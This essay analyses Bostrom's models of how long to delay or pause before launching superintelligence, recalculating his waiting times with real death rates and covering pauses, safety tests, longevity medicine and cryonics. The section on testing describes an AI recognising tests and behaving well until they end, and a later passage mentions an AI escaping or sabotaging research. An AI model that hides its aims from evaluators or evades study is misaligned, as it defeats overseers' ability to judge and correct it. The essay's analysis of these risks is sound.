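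| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

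The waiting times come from Bostrom's table, with one correction. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the table gives 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 percent risk. A reader who rebuilt the model pointed out that the figure should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

Launching early makes sense if safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent. If research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of people die, so even that year does more harm than good. If research removes 90 percent a year, the risk falls to half a percent after two years, and waiting longer has little benefit. Rates in between justify the longest waits. With the same starting risk and steady progress, the maximum is about 9.6 years,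 when research removes 7 or 8 percent of the remaining risk each year.

In the model, launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. The same reader noted that if a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 percent. Waiting longer would make the launch safer for those still alive, but at the death rate Bostrom assumes, too many people would die before the launch.

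### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time. He discounts later years by 3 percent a year, then assumes life after the launch is twice as good, and finally assumes that extra years are worth less the longer a life gets (using his middle value of γ, 0.26). Each row of the next table keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Model | 10% progress, from 20% | 10% progress, from 50% | 10% progress, from 80% | 1% progress, from 50% | 1% progress, from 80% |
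|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | none | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| And life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | none | 27.1 years |
| And extra years losing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting adds the discount rate, ρ, to the denominator of the threshold formula, which lowers the threshold and lengthens the wait. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, that shortens the wait again, as explained earlier. The last change makes people only moderately more cautious. Even with γ at 0.35, the top of Bostrom's range, the wait from 50 percent rises only from 8.4 to 9.0 years.

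Some of the waits in Bostrom's full tables are so long that, in practice, they amount to advice never to launch. With 3 percent discounting and safety progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 142 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and 612 years if it starts at 80 percent. Nobody alive today would see either launch unless aging were cured some other way. The model gives a date only because it assumes that people die at a constant rate however old they get, which leaves about 1,900 of today's 8.2 billion people alive after 612 years.

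### Recalculating with the real death rate

The same assumption causes a larger problem at the other end of life. Bostrom gets an annual death rate of 2.5 percent by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average, which would be right if everyone faced the same risk of death at every age. At that rate, 205 million people would die each year, or about 560,000 a day. Bostrom's introduction gives the number as 170,000 a day, which is about 0.76 percent of people a year.

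Both figures are compatible with an average of 40 more years of life, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so few will die next year and most will die several decades from now. The average matters when choosing between launching now and never launching, but the choice between launching now and launching next year depends on how many people will die in the coming year. The derivation above shows this, since its balance of gains and losses includes the death rate at that moment but not life expectancy without AI.

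Replacing 2.5 percent with 0.76 percent, and leaving everything else as it was, gives a threshold of

(0.00756 − 0.00071)/(0.00756 + 0.10536) = 6.1%

A 20 percent risk takes 11.3 years to fall that far at 10 percent a year, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

This slightly overstates the wait, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. The United Nations projections described earlier imply that about 650 million of them will die in ten years and 1.8 billion in 25. Yearly deaths that start at 62 million and rise by 0.8 million a year roughly fit both totals. In that case, the risk falls to the threshold of 7.4 percent after nine and a half years, when the death rate among the survivors is 0.92 percent. If the death rate instead rises smoothly by 3.7 percent a year, which keeps the average remaining life at exactly 40 years, the wait is a little over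 eight years. So the eight-month wait becomes roughly eight to eleven years.

The next table repeats the calculation for other cases in which research removes a tenth of the risk each year. The last column uses the death rate that rises in line with the UN projections.

| Assumptions | Starting risk | Wait at 2.5% | Wait at 0.76% | Wait at 0.76%, rising with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 20% | 8 months | 11.3 years | 9.5 years |
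| | 50% | 9.4 years | 20.0 years | 16.7 years |
| 3% discounting, same quality | 20% | 2.6 years | 13.6 years | 11.3 years |
| | 50% | 11.3 years | 22.3 years | 18.5 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 20% | none | 2.4 years | 2.3 years |
| | 50% | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 10.5 years |

These are new calculations with Bostrom's equations. Neither he nor the readers who commented on the online version ran the model with the real death rate. Using that rate matters least in the last pair of rows, where waiting is bad mainly because a better life starts later, not because people die in the meantime. Even there, the result changes from "launch at once" to a wait of more than two years.

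With a low starting risk of 5 percent and no discounting, launching immediately is still best, though the threshold is now only about one percentage point higher than the risk. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest wait that any steady rate of progress can justify rises from under 10 years to about 21, so Bostrom's summary of his results no longer holds. He had concluded that the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years unless the risk is very high and progress is slow.

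The exact launch date matters less than it may seem from these figures. The table below shows the share of people alive today who would still be alive after the launch, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Launch | At Bostrom's death rate | At the real rate, rising with age |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| In 5 years | 77.8% | 84.7% |
| In 10 years | 72.4% | 85.5% |
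| In 15 years | 65.9% | 84.0% |
| In 20 years | 59.2% | 80.9% |

At the real death rate, a ten-year wait saves about 450 million more people than an immediate launch. Any wait between five and fifteen years achieves most of that gain, and even a twenty-year wait saves slightly more people than launching now.

A defender of the 2.5 percent figure could say that it also covers other dangers. Bostrom told a reader that a big nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could be devastating for people alive today even if humanity eventually recovered. That is true, and such dangers should be part of the death rate. But making up the difference would take another 143 million expected deaths a year, more than twice the number who now die of all causes combined. (Old and seriously ill people do face death rates of 2.5 percent or more, so the original table may describe their interests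 better than everyone's.)

Bostrom also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, since the models are meant to illustrate patterns. Those patterns still hold: higher risk justifies longer waits, and very slow or very fast progress justifies shorter ones. But the paper's best-known conclusion, that delays should usually be short, depends on the numbers.

### How much safety a year must buy

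As a rule of thumb, the recalculation suggests that a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points, because about 0.76 percent of them would die during that year.

The rule is a little too strict when the launch is very dangerous, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. At a 20 percent risk, reducing the risk by about half a percentage point is enough. The rule is also too strict for anyone who expects smaller gains from medicine. In the middle estimate given earlier, a year's delay loses 1.1 billion life-years, or 0.13 years per person. A catastrophe would take 40 or more years from each person, so reducing the risk by about a third of a percentage point would justify the delay.

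The more impatient people are for a better life, the more each year of waiting must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. If the risk is 20 percent, someone who discounts the future at 3 percent a year and expects life to become twice as good should want each year of waiting to cut the risk by about 1.5 percentage points.

Whether a year of delay adds that much safety is mostly a guess. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives one of the few explicit estimates. It starts from a 50 percent chance that a superintelligence created that year would cause an existential catastrophe. McAleese thought the chance could be 90 percent or more if nobody had worked on alignment (getting an AI's goals to match what people want), but lowered it because of the limited work already done. McAleese also put it above the philosopher Toby Ord's 10 percent for the whole century,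 because Ord had assumed a serious effort to reduce the danger.

McAleese then guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so that solving the problem would take around 50 years. Researchers tackle the easiest problems first, which should slow progress. But their numbers are growing, and their experiments become more relevant as the AI systems they study come to resemble the dangerous ones. McAleese supposed that these effects roughly cancel out, so that the risk falls by the same amount each year. In Bostrom's model, the yearly reduction instead shrinks as the risk falls.

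Assuming that safety research cuts the risk from AI by one percentage point a year, McAleese's numbers support either an immediate launch or a wait of nearly three decades, depending on the death rate. If the risk is 50 percent and 2.5 percent of people die each year, a year's wait must cut the risk by about 1.2 points to benefit people alive today, so they should launch at once. At the real death rate, the wait needs to cut the risk by only 0.3 points. The required cut rises as people age, but it stays below one point for about 28 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 22 percent.

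The guess could easily be wrong. McAleese aimed only to be within a factor of ten. If research reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point a year, launching immediately would be best at either death rate. The guess also dates from 2022, when AI systems were much weaker.

Another approach starts from the delays that might actually happen. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need. The most ambitious relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. A plan that depends on the US government alone allows one to three years, and one that depends on a leading AI company using its head start allows two to nine months. The next table shows how far the risk would have to fall during such delays for people alive today to be better off than with an immediate launch.

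| Delay | People alive today who die in the meantime | A 20% risk must fall below | A 50% risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 47 million | 19.5% | 49.7% |
| 3 years | 190 million | 18.1% | 48.8% |
| 10 years | 650 million | 13.1% | 45.7% |

If the present risk is anywhere near these levels, the required improvements are small, and three years of serious work could probably cut a 20 percent risk by two points. The case for delay is weaker at lower risks. Some people who favor a slowdown think it plausible that five years would halve the risk. About 320 million people alive today would die in that time, so such a slowdown would benefit the group only if the risk started above about 7.5 percent. The survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier gave median estimates of 5 and 10 percent, one below that threshold and one above it. However, the calculation needs the risk of launching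 today, which would be higher than these estimates if the researchers assumed that safety work would continue until such AI arrives.

People who care about humanity's survival rather than their own can use nearly the same rule with a different death rate. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when the yearly chance of such an extinction equals the proportional yearly gain in the probability of a safe launch. If research removes a constant fraction r of the AI risk each year, that time comes when the AI risk has fallen to h/(h + r), where h is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

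With h at 0.1 percent and a tenth of the AI risk removed each year, the threshold is about 0.9 percent, and a 20 percent risk takes 29 years to fall that far. Replacing h with the real death rate of 0.76 percent raises the threshold to 6.7 percent, close to the 6.1 percent above. So someone who cares about humanity's survival should wait much longer than someone who cares about people alive today, even if they agree about the danger of AI and the pace of safety research. The gap would close if other threats to humanity were several times greater. But McAleese, using Ord's figures, puts the risk from natural threats such as asteroids at only about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point a year, so only human-made dangers could justify much hurry.

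### Whether the wait would ever end

One reader worried that following the model would postpone the launch forever. If the model gives a three-year delay now, the people alive a year later will also have 40 years left on average, so running it again would give another three-year delay, and so on every year.

Bostrom's basic model sets the level of risk at which to launch, rather than the length of the wait, so recalculating later does not postpone the launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it reaches the launch threshold of 18.6 percent after 9.4 years. After three years the risk has fallen to 36.5 percent, and a new calculation with the same threshold gives a remaining wait of 6.4 years. If only people alive today count, and their death rate rises as they age, the threshold rises over time and the launch comes a little sooner than it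 would with a constant death rate.

The worry is more justified if safety research makes less progress than expected. Suppose planners expect to cut the risk by a tenth each year, but it stays at 50 percent. Every year they would calculate that they should wait another 9.4 years. To stop postponing the launch, they would have to notice that progress had stopped, in which case the basic model favors launching at once.

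The version in which extra years lose value has a technical flaw that can produce endless delay. It counts only the years a person lives from now on, so someone who dies today counts as having had no life, and the first few days of waiting become enormously valuable. At a 20 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 3.1 days. If people reran the model three days later, again leaving out the years they had already lived, the best wait would be another three days. They could repeat this for more than 200 years before the recommended wait dropped below one day. People can avoid the repeated delay by sticking to the original plan or by counting the years they have already lived.

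Bostrom describes two ways people could keep postponing the launch. People often feel immediate costs far more strongly than distant ones, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. They may therefore postpone the launch when the date arrives, and do the same at the next date. The decision may also always rest with people who are neither very old nor very sick, and whose own interests favor waiting a few more decades. After those decades, a new group in the same position will have replaced them. He thinks competition between AI developers would probably prevent such delays, and that the danger is greater if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the date.

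## Moving fast to AGI and pausing before deployment

The waiting times above assume that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety research removes the same fraction of the risk every year. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a more detailed model, which leads him to advise "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

### Safety progress before and after AGI

Phase 1 of the model lasts from now until AGI is technically ready to deploy. During this time, safety researchers can study weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over to AGI, but they do not yet know how it will be designed. Phase 2 is the deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it. Researchers can then examine the real system, run it in confinement, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by diminishing returns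 as researchers run out of easy problems.

He works through eight scenarios with different timings and rates of progress. In scenario 3, AGI is five years away. If a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the risk falls as follows.

| Stage | Length | Remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 15.5% |
| Phase 2a: first months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% | 10.8% |
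| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% | 8.1% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% | 6.3% |
| Phase 2d | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good after AGI exists, because less than four months of safety work with the finished system removes slightly more risk than five years of safety work beforehand.

The best pause in scenario 3 is 9.4 months, which ends partway through phase 2b with the risk at just over 9 percent. This assumes, as before, a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and extra years that gradually lose value. The next table gives the best pause for other starting risks and other AGI dates, with the same rates of progress.

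| AGI arrives | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep appearing because Bostrom assumes that progress slows down at those points. The model gives a good reason to keep pausing while safety research is advancing quickly. It cannot predict how long that will last, and Bostrom offers no data for the rates or the durations.

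### Why the model favors hurrying

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten phase 1, even to zero. In scenario 3 with a 20 percent risk, the best plan is then to get AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The launch comes 3.7 years before AGI would have arrived by default. This plan skips the five years in which safety research is slow and does the research during the pause, when it is fast.

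| | AGI in five years | AGI at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 9.4 months | 1.3 years |
| Launch | 5.8 years from now | 1.3 years from now |
| Risk at launch | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| People alive today who survive, at Bostrom's death rate | 78.4% | 86.7% |
| People alive today who survive, at the real death rate | 86.5% | 88.7% |

Launching four and a half years sooner adds only about one percentage point of risk, and far fewer people die waiting. As in the simpler model, Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year exaggerates the benefit of hurrying. At the real rate, the fast plan saves about 2 percent more of the people alive today, rather than 8 percent more. The fast plan is still the best one for a 20 percent risk. With AGI five years away, the best pause grows from 9.4 months to 1.3 years.

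At a 50 percent risk, Bostrom's table again puts the best launch 3.7 years before the default date, when AGI would have arrived anyway. With the real death rate and his other settings unchanged, the best launch comes between six and seven years from now, one to two years after the default date, so hurrying through phase 1 gains nothing.

The model also assumes that developers can speed up without making AGI more dangerous, apart from the lost years of research. If AGI arrived one year sooner in scenario 3 and the pause still lasted 1.3 years, only about an additional third of a percent of today's population would survive at the real death rate. That gain would disappear if the rush raised the risk at launch by another 0.4 percentage points, perhaps because developers were less prepared.

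### Letting test results set the date

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. Nobody will know this in practice, so Bostrom adds safety tests. When AGI first exists, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Safety work lowers the risk over time, and researchers run a new test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk has a 30 percent chance of failing a test.

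By the time of the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40 percent. A safe system is more likely to pass than a dangerous one, so a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The decision-maker then compares launching now with waiting for more safety work and another test. They launch once the estimated risk is low enough and otherwise keep working, rather than choosing a date in advance.

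If AGI were available now and progress followed the rates in scenario 3, the rule would delay launch by an average of 1.4 years for a system that starts at 1 percent risk, 2.7 years at 20 percent and 8.9 years at 99 percent. Without tests, every system would launch after 3.9 years. Testing raises the overall average wait to about five years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk slightly, because it is no longer worth holding back systems that look safe.

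These improvements are modest, partly because Bostrom assumes tests that can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results.

A more serious problem is that an AI might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. In Bostrom's model, dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. If a dangerous system could always pass, passing would not be evidence of safety, and the average risk at the first test would still be 40 percent even though the decision-maker believed it was 24 percent. Each further pass would make the decision-maker more overconfident.

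Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well hide its aims or its intelligence. He adds that growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's research, suggests that current systems are already beginning to develop the awareness this requires. To counter this, researchers can study a system's internal workings or disguise tests as ordinary work. Until such methods are reliable, the decision-maker should treat a passed test as weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model, and a failed test as stronger evidence of danger.

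### Whether most safety progress will come late

The case for pausing depends on the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. If safety research instead kept removing 5 percent of the remaining risk per year, no pause would be best in scenario 3 with a 20 percent starting risk, at either death rate.

The history of alignment research gives the idea some support. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on and relied on theory and small demonstrations. Much of that work has had little bearing on the systems companies later built. Researchers can now test a proposed method on a capable model within days, and the model can help write the code.

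The AI researcher Tom Davidson similarly argues that an international pause in two years would be better than one now. He thinks it could plausibly be ten times as useful, because AI would then be able to help solve the problems the pause was meant to address. He also thinks that pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Davidson calls these views very tentative and supports efforts to make a pause more likely. For a given total delay, he would rather slow down than stop, so that researchers can deal with problems as they arise.

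Advocates of an earlier pause reply that the world can pause more than once. A pause now could create the inspections and agreements that a later one would need, and give researchers time to make the next AIs more trustworthy assistants. Without that time, AI may become very good at coding and persuasion before it can reliably judge whether an alignment argument is sound. Safety research at that stage would produce many convincing papers without necessarily reducing the risk.

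Holding AGI back also has dangers. Bostrom notes that systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or help to trigger a major war. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause in scenario 3 would fall from 9.4 to 3.6 months. The model leaves out the chance that the AI escapes or sabotages the research while its developers are still studying it, which could cause a catastrophe before deployment.

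### Racing to the edge

One reader of Bostrom's paper compared the plan to a car stunt, "the Tokyo Drift strategy", in which the driver accelerates toward a cliff and pulls the handbrake at the last second. The driver has to know where the edge is and stop in time, and AI developers may be unable to do either. AGI may arrive gradually, with no clear moment to pause. Companies that have spent years racing may also be unwilling to stop when they are close to their goal.

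If the pause never happens, hurrying can be worse than not hurrying. Take scenario 3 with a 20 percent risk, and suppose that competition forces developers to launch as soon as they have AGI. At the real death rate, about 81 percent of people alive today survive if AGI takes the full five years, compared with 80 percent if it arrives at once. With a pause of 1.3 years in both cases, the faster path is ahead by about one percentage point. So even on the measure of how many people alive today survive, speed helps only if the pause is likely to follow. (Someone impatient for a better life has a further reason to hurry.)

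Competition makes AI arrive sooner, but it also makes a pause harder. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. Such a lead could cover the 3.6 months of phase 2a but probably not the whole 1.3 years. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author dispute the claim a government might make that it has to race because its rivals will. They argue that racing is not in the interest of even powerful nations, because the case for it underestimates the risks, overestimates what the winner would gain and neglects the alternatives. If they are right, it could be in a country's own interest to take more time over phase 1.

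There may not be much of phase 1 left to shorten. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps as soon as late 2026, or maybe a few years later. If AGI is a year away, hurrying can bring it forward by at most a year, so only the "slow to berth" half of the slogan would still matter much. The best pause is then close to the figures for AGI arriving now, or about 1.3 years for a starting risk of either 20 or 50 percent.

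Bostrom expects technical difficulty and competitive investment to mostly determine how long it takes to reach AGI, whereas company leaders or governments may be able to choose how long to pause before deployment. He also thinks that small changes to the length of the pause would probably affect the outcome more than equally small changes to the date of AGI.

### Kinds of pause

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause and take extra precautions. The company stays ahead during the pause, nobody has to build an enforcement system, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is strong, the competitor might agree to stop too. But such a pause may be very short.

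A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom thinks it could last too long, especially if it grew out of a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A moratorium might also move AI work into the military or make it easier for a government to seize power. In theory, a rule that allowed deployment once a system met safety standards would be better than a ban, but officials would struggle to write the standards precisely enough.

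An international ban with effective inspections could prevent governments from continuing AI development in military programs. It also has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because there would be nowhere left to develop AI, and Bostrom worries that the enforcement system could become a step toward global totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. He sees more promise in limited agreements. For example, if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle.

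### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends, leaving society less time to adjust. Regulation may become box-ticking, countries may cheat, activists may turn violent, and AI companies may unite defensively and sideline safety researchers. A pause could also damage the economy or become a permanent ban without anyone having decided on one.

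A supporter of pausing, replying to Bostrom online, called most of the list "strawmen". He argued that secret projects, military exemptions and cheating are ways of failing to get a pause, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. He conceded that a pause in 2023 might have been too early but thought a pause in 2026 was unlikely to be. He said that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without making the world totalitarian, and that large data centers are no harder to control. He also said the pause would not be permanent, because it would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking.

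The reply is a fair defense of a well-run pause, but people deciding whether to campaign for a pause can't be sure of getting a well-run one, so they need to weigh the chance of failure. In scenario 3 with a 20 percent starting risk, a successful pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk from 15.5 to 8.1 percent. If the attempt has an even chance of failing, and failure wastes the same 1.3 years, then at the real death rate failure would have to raise the risk by more than about five and a half percentage points for the attempt to be worse, on average, for people alive today than not trying. Some of the items on Bostrom's list, such as driving the work into a secret military program, might raise it that much, but a wasted year or some pointless paperwork would not.

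Several of the dangers are also smaller for the late, short pause that Bostrom favors. Chips improve less in nine months than in ten years, and a pause that begins after AGI exists is unlikely to seem premature. But the danger of cheating may be greater, because any company or country that broke the agreement could launch AGI almost immediately.

Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves "imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He does think the analysis bears on measures such as chip export restrictions, data center taxes and laws that make layoffs harder, which governments consider mainly for other reasons. These measures would probably slow AI a little, and it would help to know whether that counts for or against them.

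## Saving people alive today without superintelligence

People alive today would lose less by waiting longer for superintelligence if something else could save them. The main candidates are medicine that slows or reverses aging, which human researchers or specialized AI might discover, and preservation of the dead for later revival.

### Longevity medicine and specialized AI

The most ambitious approach to aging is partial reprogramming, which switches on genes that are active in embryos to restore an old cell's youthful features without changing its type, such as nerve or skin. The three-gene treatment that restored some vision in old mice, now called ER-100, is being tried in people. In April 2026 an ophthalmologist in California injected it into the left eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026).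 A virus carries the genes into the cells, and they stay on only while the patient takes an antibiotic.

The first results came in October. DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) reports that two of the first three glaucoma patients showed signs of better vision in parts of their visual field after 56 days, and that none had a serious side effect. All three received the lowest dose. The eight-week course of antibiotics was only just ending, so nobody yet knows whether the improvement lasts.

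This is a long way from a treatment for aging. The trial's first phase will include 12 glaucoma patients, may last five years and will test only safety. In Ledford (2026), *World-first*, the longevity entrepreneur Matt Kaeberlein says that the potential for catastrophic side effects is high, which makes the eye a sensible place to start. The company behind ER-100 says it hopes to rejuvenate whole bodies someday but is not trying to now. Gene therapies also tend to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient. A cheap pill such as rapamycin could reach billions of people, but no trial has shown that it makes humans live longer.

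Specialized AI could speed up this work without the dangers of superintelligence, because a system that only predicts how proteins fold or designs molecules doesn't have to plan or act in the world. Rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug described earlier, hints at what such systems might do for aging. Öz (2026), *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, reports that six "aging clocks", which estimate biological age from blood proteins, all gave younger readings for patients on the drug. But lung disease may itself make blood look older, in which case treating the disease would improve the readings without slowing aging. According to Garth (2026), *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, researchers still have to separate the two effects.

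One reader of Bostrom's paper called the choice between superintelligence and stagnation a false dichotomy, because narrower AI could bring very large benefits. Bostrom accepts that specialized AI could produce a medical breakthrough but doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because trials and distribution take time. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

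Slowing aging would save few of the people who die during a short delay, so a large fall in deaths within a few years would require reversing aging or curing several major diseases at once.

### Preserving brains and bodies

Cryonics organizations cool a body soon after legal death, replace much of its blood with a kind of antifreeze, and store it in liquid nitrogen. The antifreeze lets the tissue harden like glass instead of forming ice crystals that would tear cells apart. Chemical fixation uses substances such as formaldehyde to lock the brain's proteins in place. Reviving a person whose brain has been fixed would require either repairing the brain at the molecular level or scanning it and running the mind on a computer.

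Nobody has revived a whole mammal from either kind of storage, but researchers have made progress with individual organs. In 2023 a team transplanted rat kidneys that had been kept cold in a glass-like state for up to 100 days. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize for a fixed and cooled pig brain whose connections between neurons still looked intact under an electron microscope. It is uncertain whether those connections are enough. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median estimate was about a 40 percent chance that a preserved brain's structure could in principle yield a working emulation of it. To save someone on a person-affecting view, the emulation must also be the same person, not just a copy who remembers being them.

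Few people could use cryonics soon. Prices range from about $28,000 to over $200,000, and the procedure works best when a team is waiting at the bedside. Organizations have preserved several hundred people, while about 62 million die each year.

Some of Bostrom's readers argued that his reasoning supports cryonics better than it supports AI. On his simplest assumptions, launching superintelligence at a 97 percent risk of killing everyone gives people an average of 42 more years, compared with 40 if nobody launches it. If cryonics has the same 97 percent chance of failing, and revived people live another 1,400 years, then people who use it would live their ordinary 40 years and have a 3 percent chance of 1,400 more, for an average of 82. If it failed, they would lose money but no years of life, and nobody else would be put at risk.

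Cryonics compares less well when AI is safer. A launch with a 20 percent risk gives an average of 1,120 years, and cryonics would need a 77 percent chance of success to match it. Revival might also require superintelligence, so cryonics makes more sense as a way of waiting for a safe launch than as a replacement for one. If everyone who died during a delay had an even chance of later revival, each year of waiting would do about half as much harm. With research removing a tenth of the AI risk each year, it would then be best to wait until the risk fell to about 3 percent before launching, instead of 6 percent at the real death rate.

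In Bostrom's basic model, launching immediately is best at a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. Another reader thought this absurd if a superintelligence could probably revive preserved brains. The model supports this objection, because waiting becomes better at Bostrom's death rate once the dead have more than about a 54 percent chance of revival. With the real death rate, waiting is better even without cryonics.

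In reply to the point about cryonics, Bostrom said there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods preserve people well enough, and have done so for decades. Yet hardly anyone has signed up, and he calls the social obstacles formidable. The prospect of waking up long after losing one's place in society also puts people off. He thinks longevity medicine would be easier to spread, though expensive treatments might not make much difference worldwide, and progress has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late instead of early.

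### How long people would wait if death rates changed

In a more detailed model, Bostrom considers what would happen if death rates changed after AGI arrived but before anyone deployed it. In the most hopeful version, they immediately fall to the level he expects after a successful launch, one death per 1,400 people a year, while in the pessimistic version they double. The table gives the best length for a pause after AGI exists, for different levels of catastrophe risk today.

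| Death rate during the pause | AGI now, 20% risk | AGI now, 50% | AGI now, 80% | AGI in 5 years, 20% risk | AGI in 5 years, 50% | AGI in 5 years, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (3% discount rate) | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 1 in 1,400 (3% discount rate) | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 1 in 1,400 (1.5% discount rate) | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years |
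| Doubled (3% discount rate) | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Nearly abolishing death can leave the best length for a pause unchanged. If AGI is available now at a 20 percent risk, fast early progress in safety research cuts the risk to about 10.5 percent in 1.3 years. After that, research removes only 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, or about half a percentage point. Someone who discounts the future at 3 percent a year and expects life to become twice as good still wants the better life to begin soon, even if hardly anyone dies in the meantime. Another year of waiting would lose them about 1.2 percent of the value of a successful launch, which is more than the extra safety is worth.

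At a 1.5 percent discount rate, the loss from waiting falls to about 0.6 percent, and the best pause lengthens to 5.1 years. Someone who didn't discount at all and expected no improvement in the quality of life would have no reason to launch superintelligence, because people would already live as long as they could with it.

If AGI is five years away and the risk is 20 percent, the cure adds nothing, because the best pause at the real death rate is already 1.3 years.

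Even before a treatment for aging exists, expecting one could affect when people choose to launch superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, when AI is much safer. He estimates that during the wait, people would die at the usual rate for five years and at a tenth of that rate for the next 45, which is about as many deaths as in 9.5 years now.

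Bostrom's example works only if the death rate falls by 90 percent. Slowing a person's decline by 90 percent would only keep their risk of death close to its present level. An 85-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would face roughly the same chance each year after that, so few people of that age would live to see a launch 50 years away. The example describes the prospects of healthy young adults fairly well, but old people would need rejuvenation to live that long.

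### How likely a breakthrough would have to be

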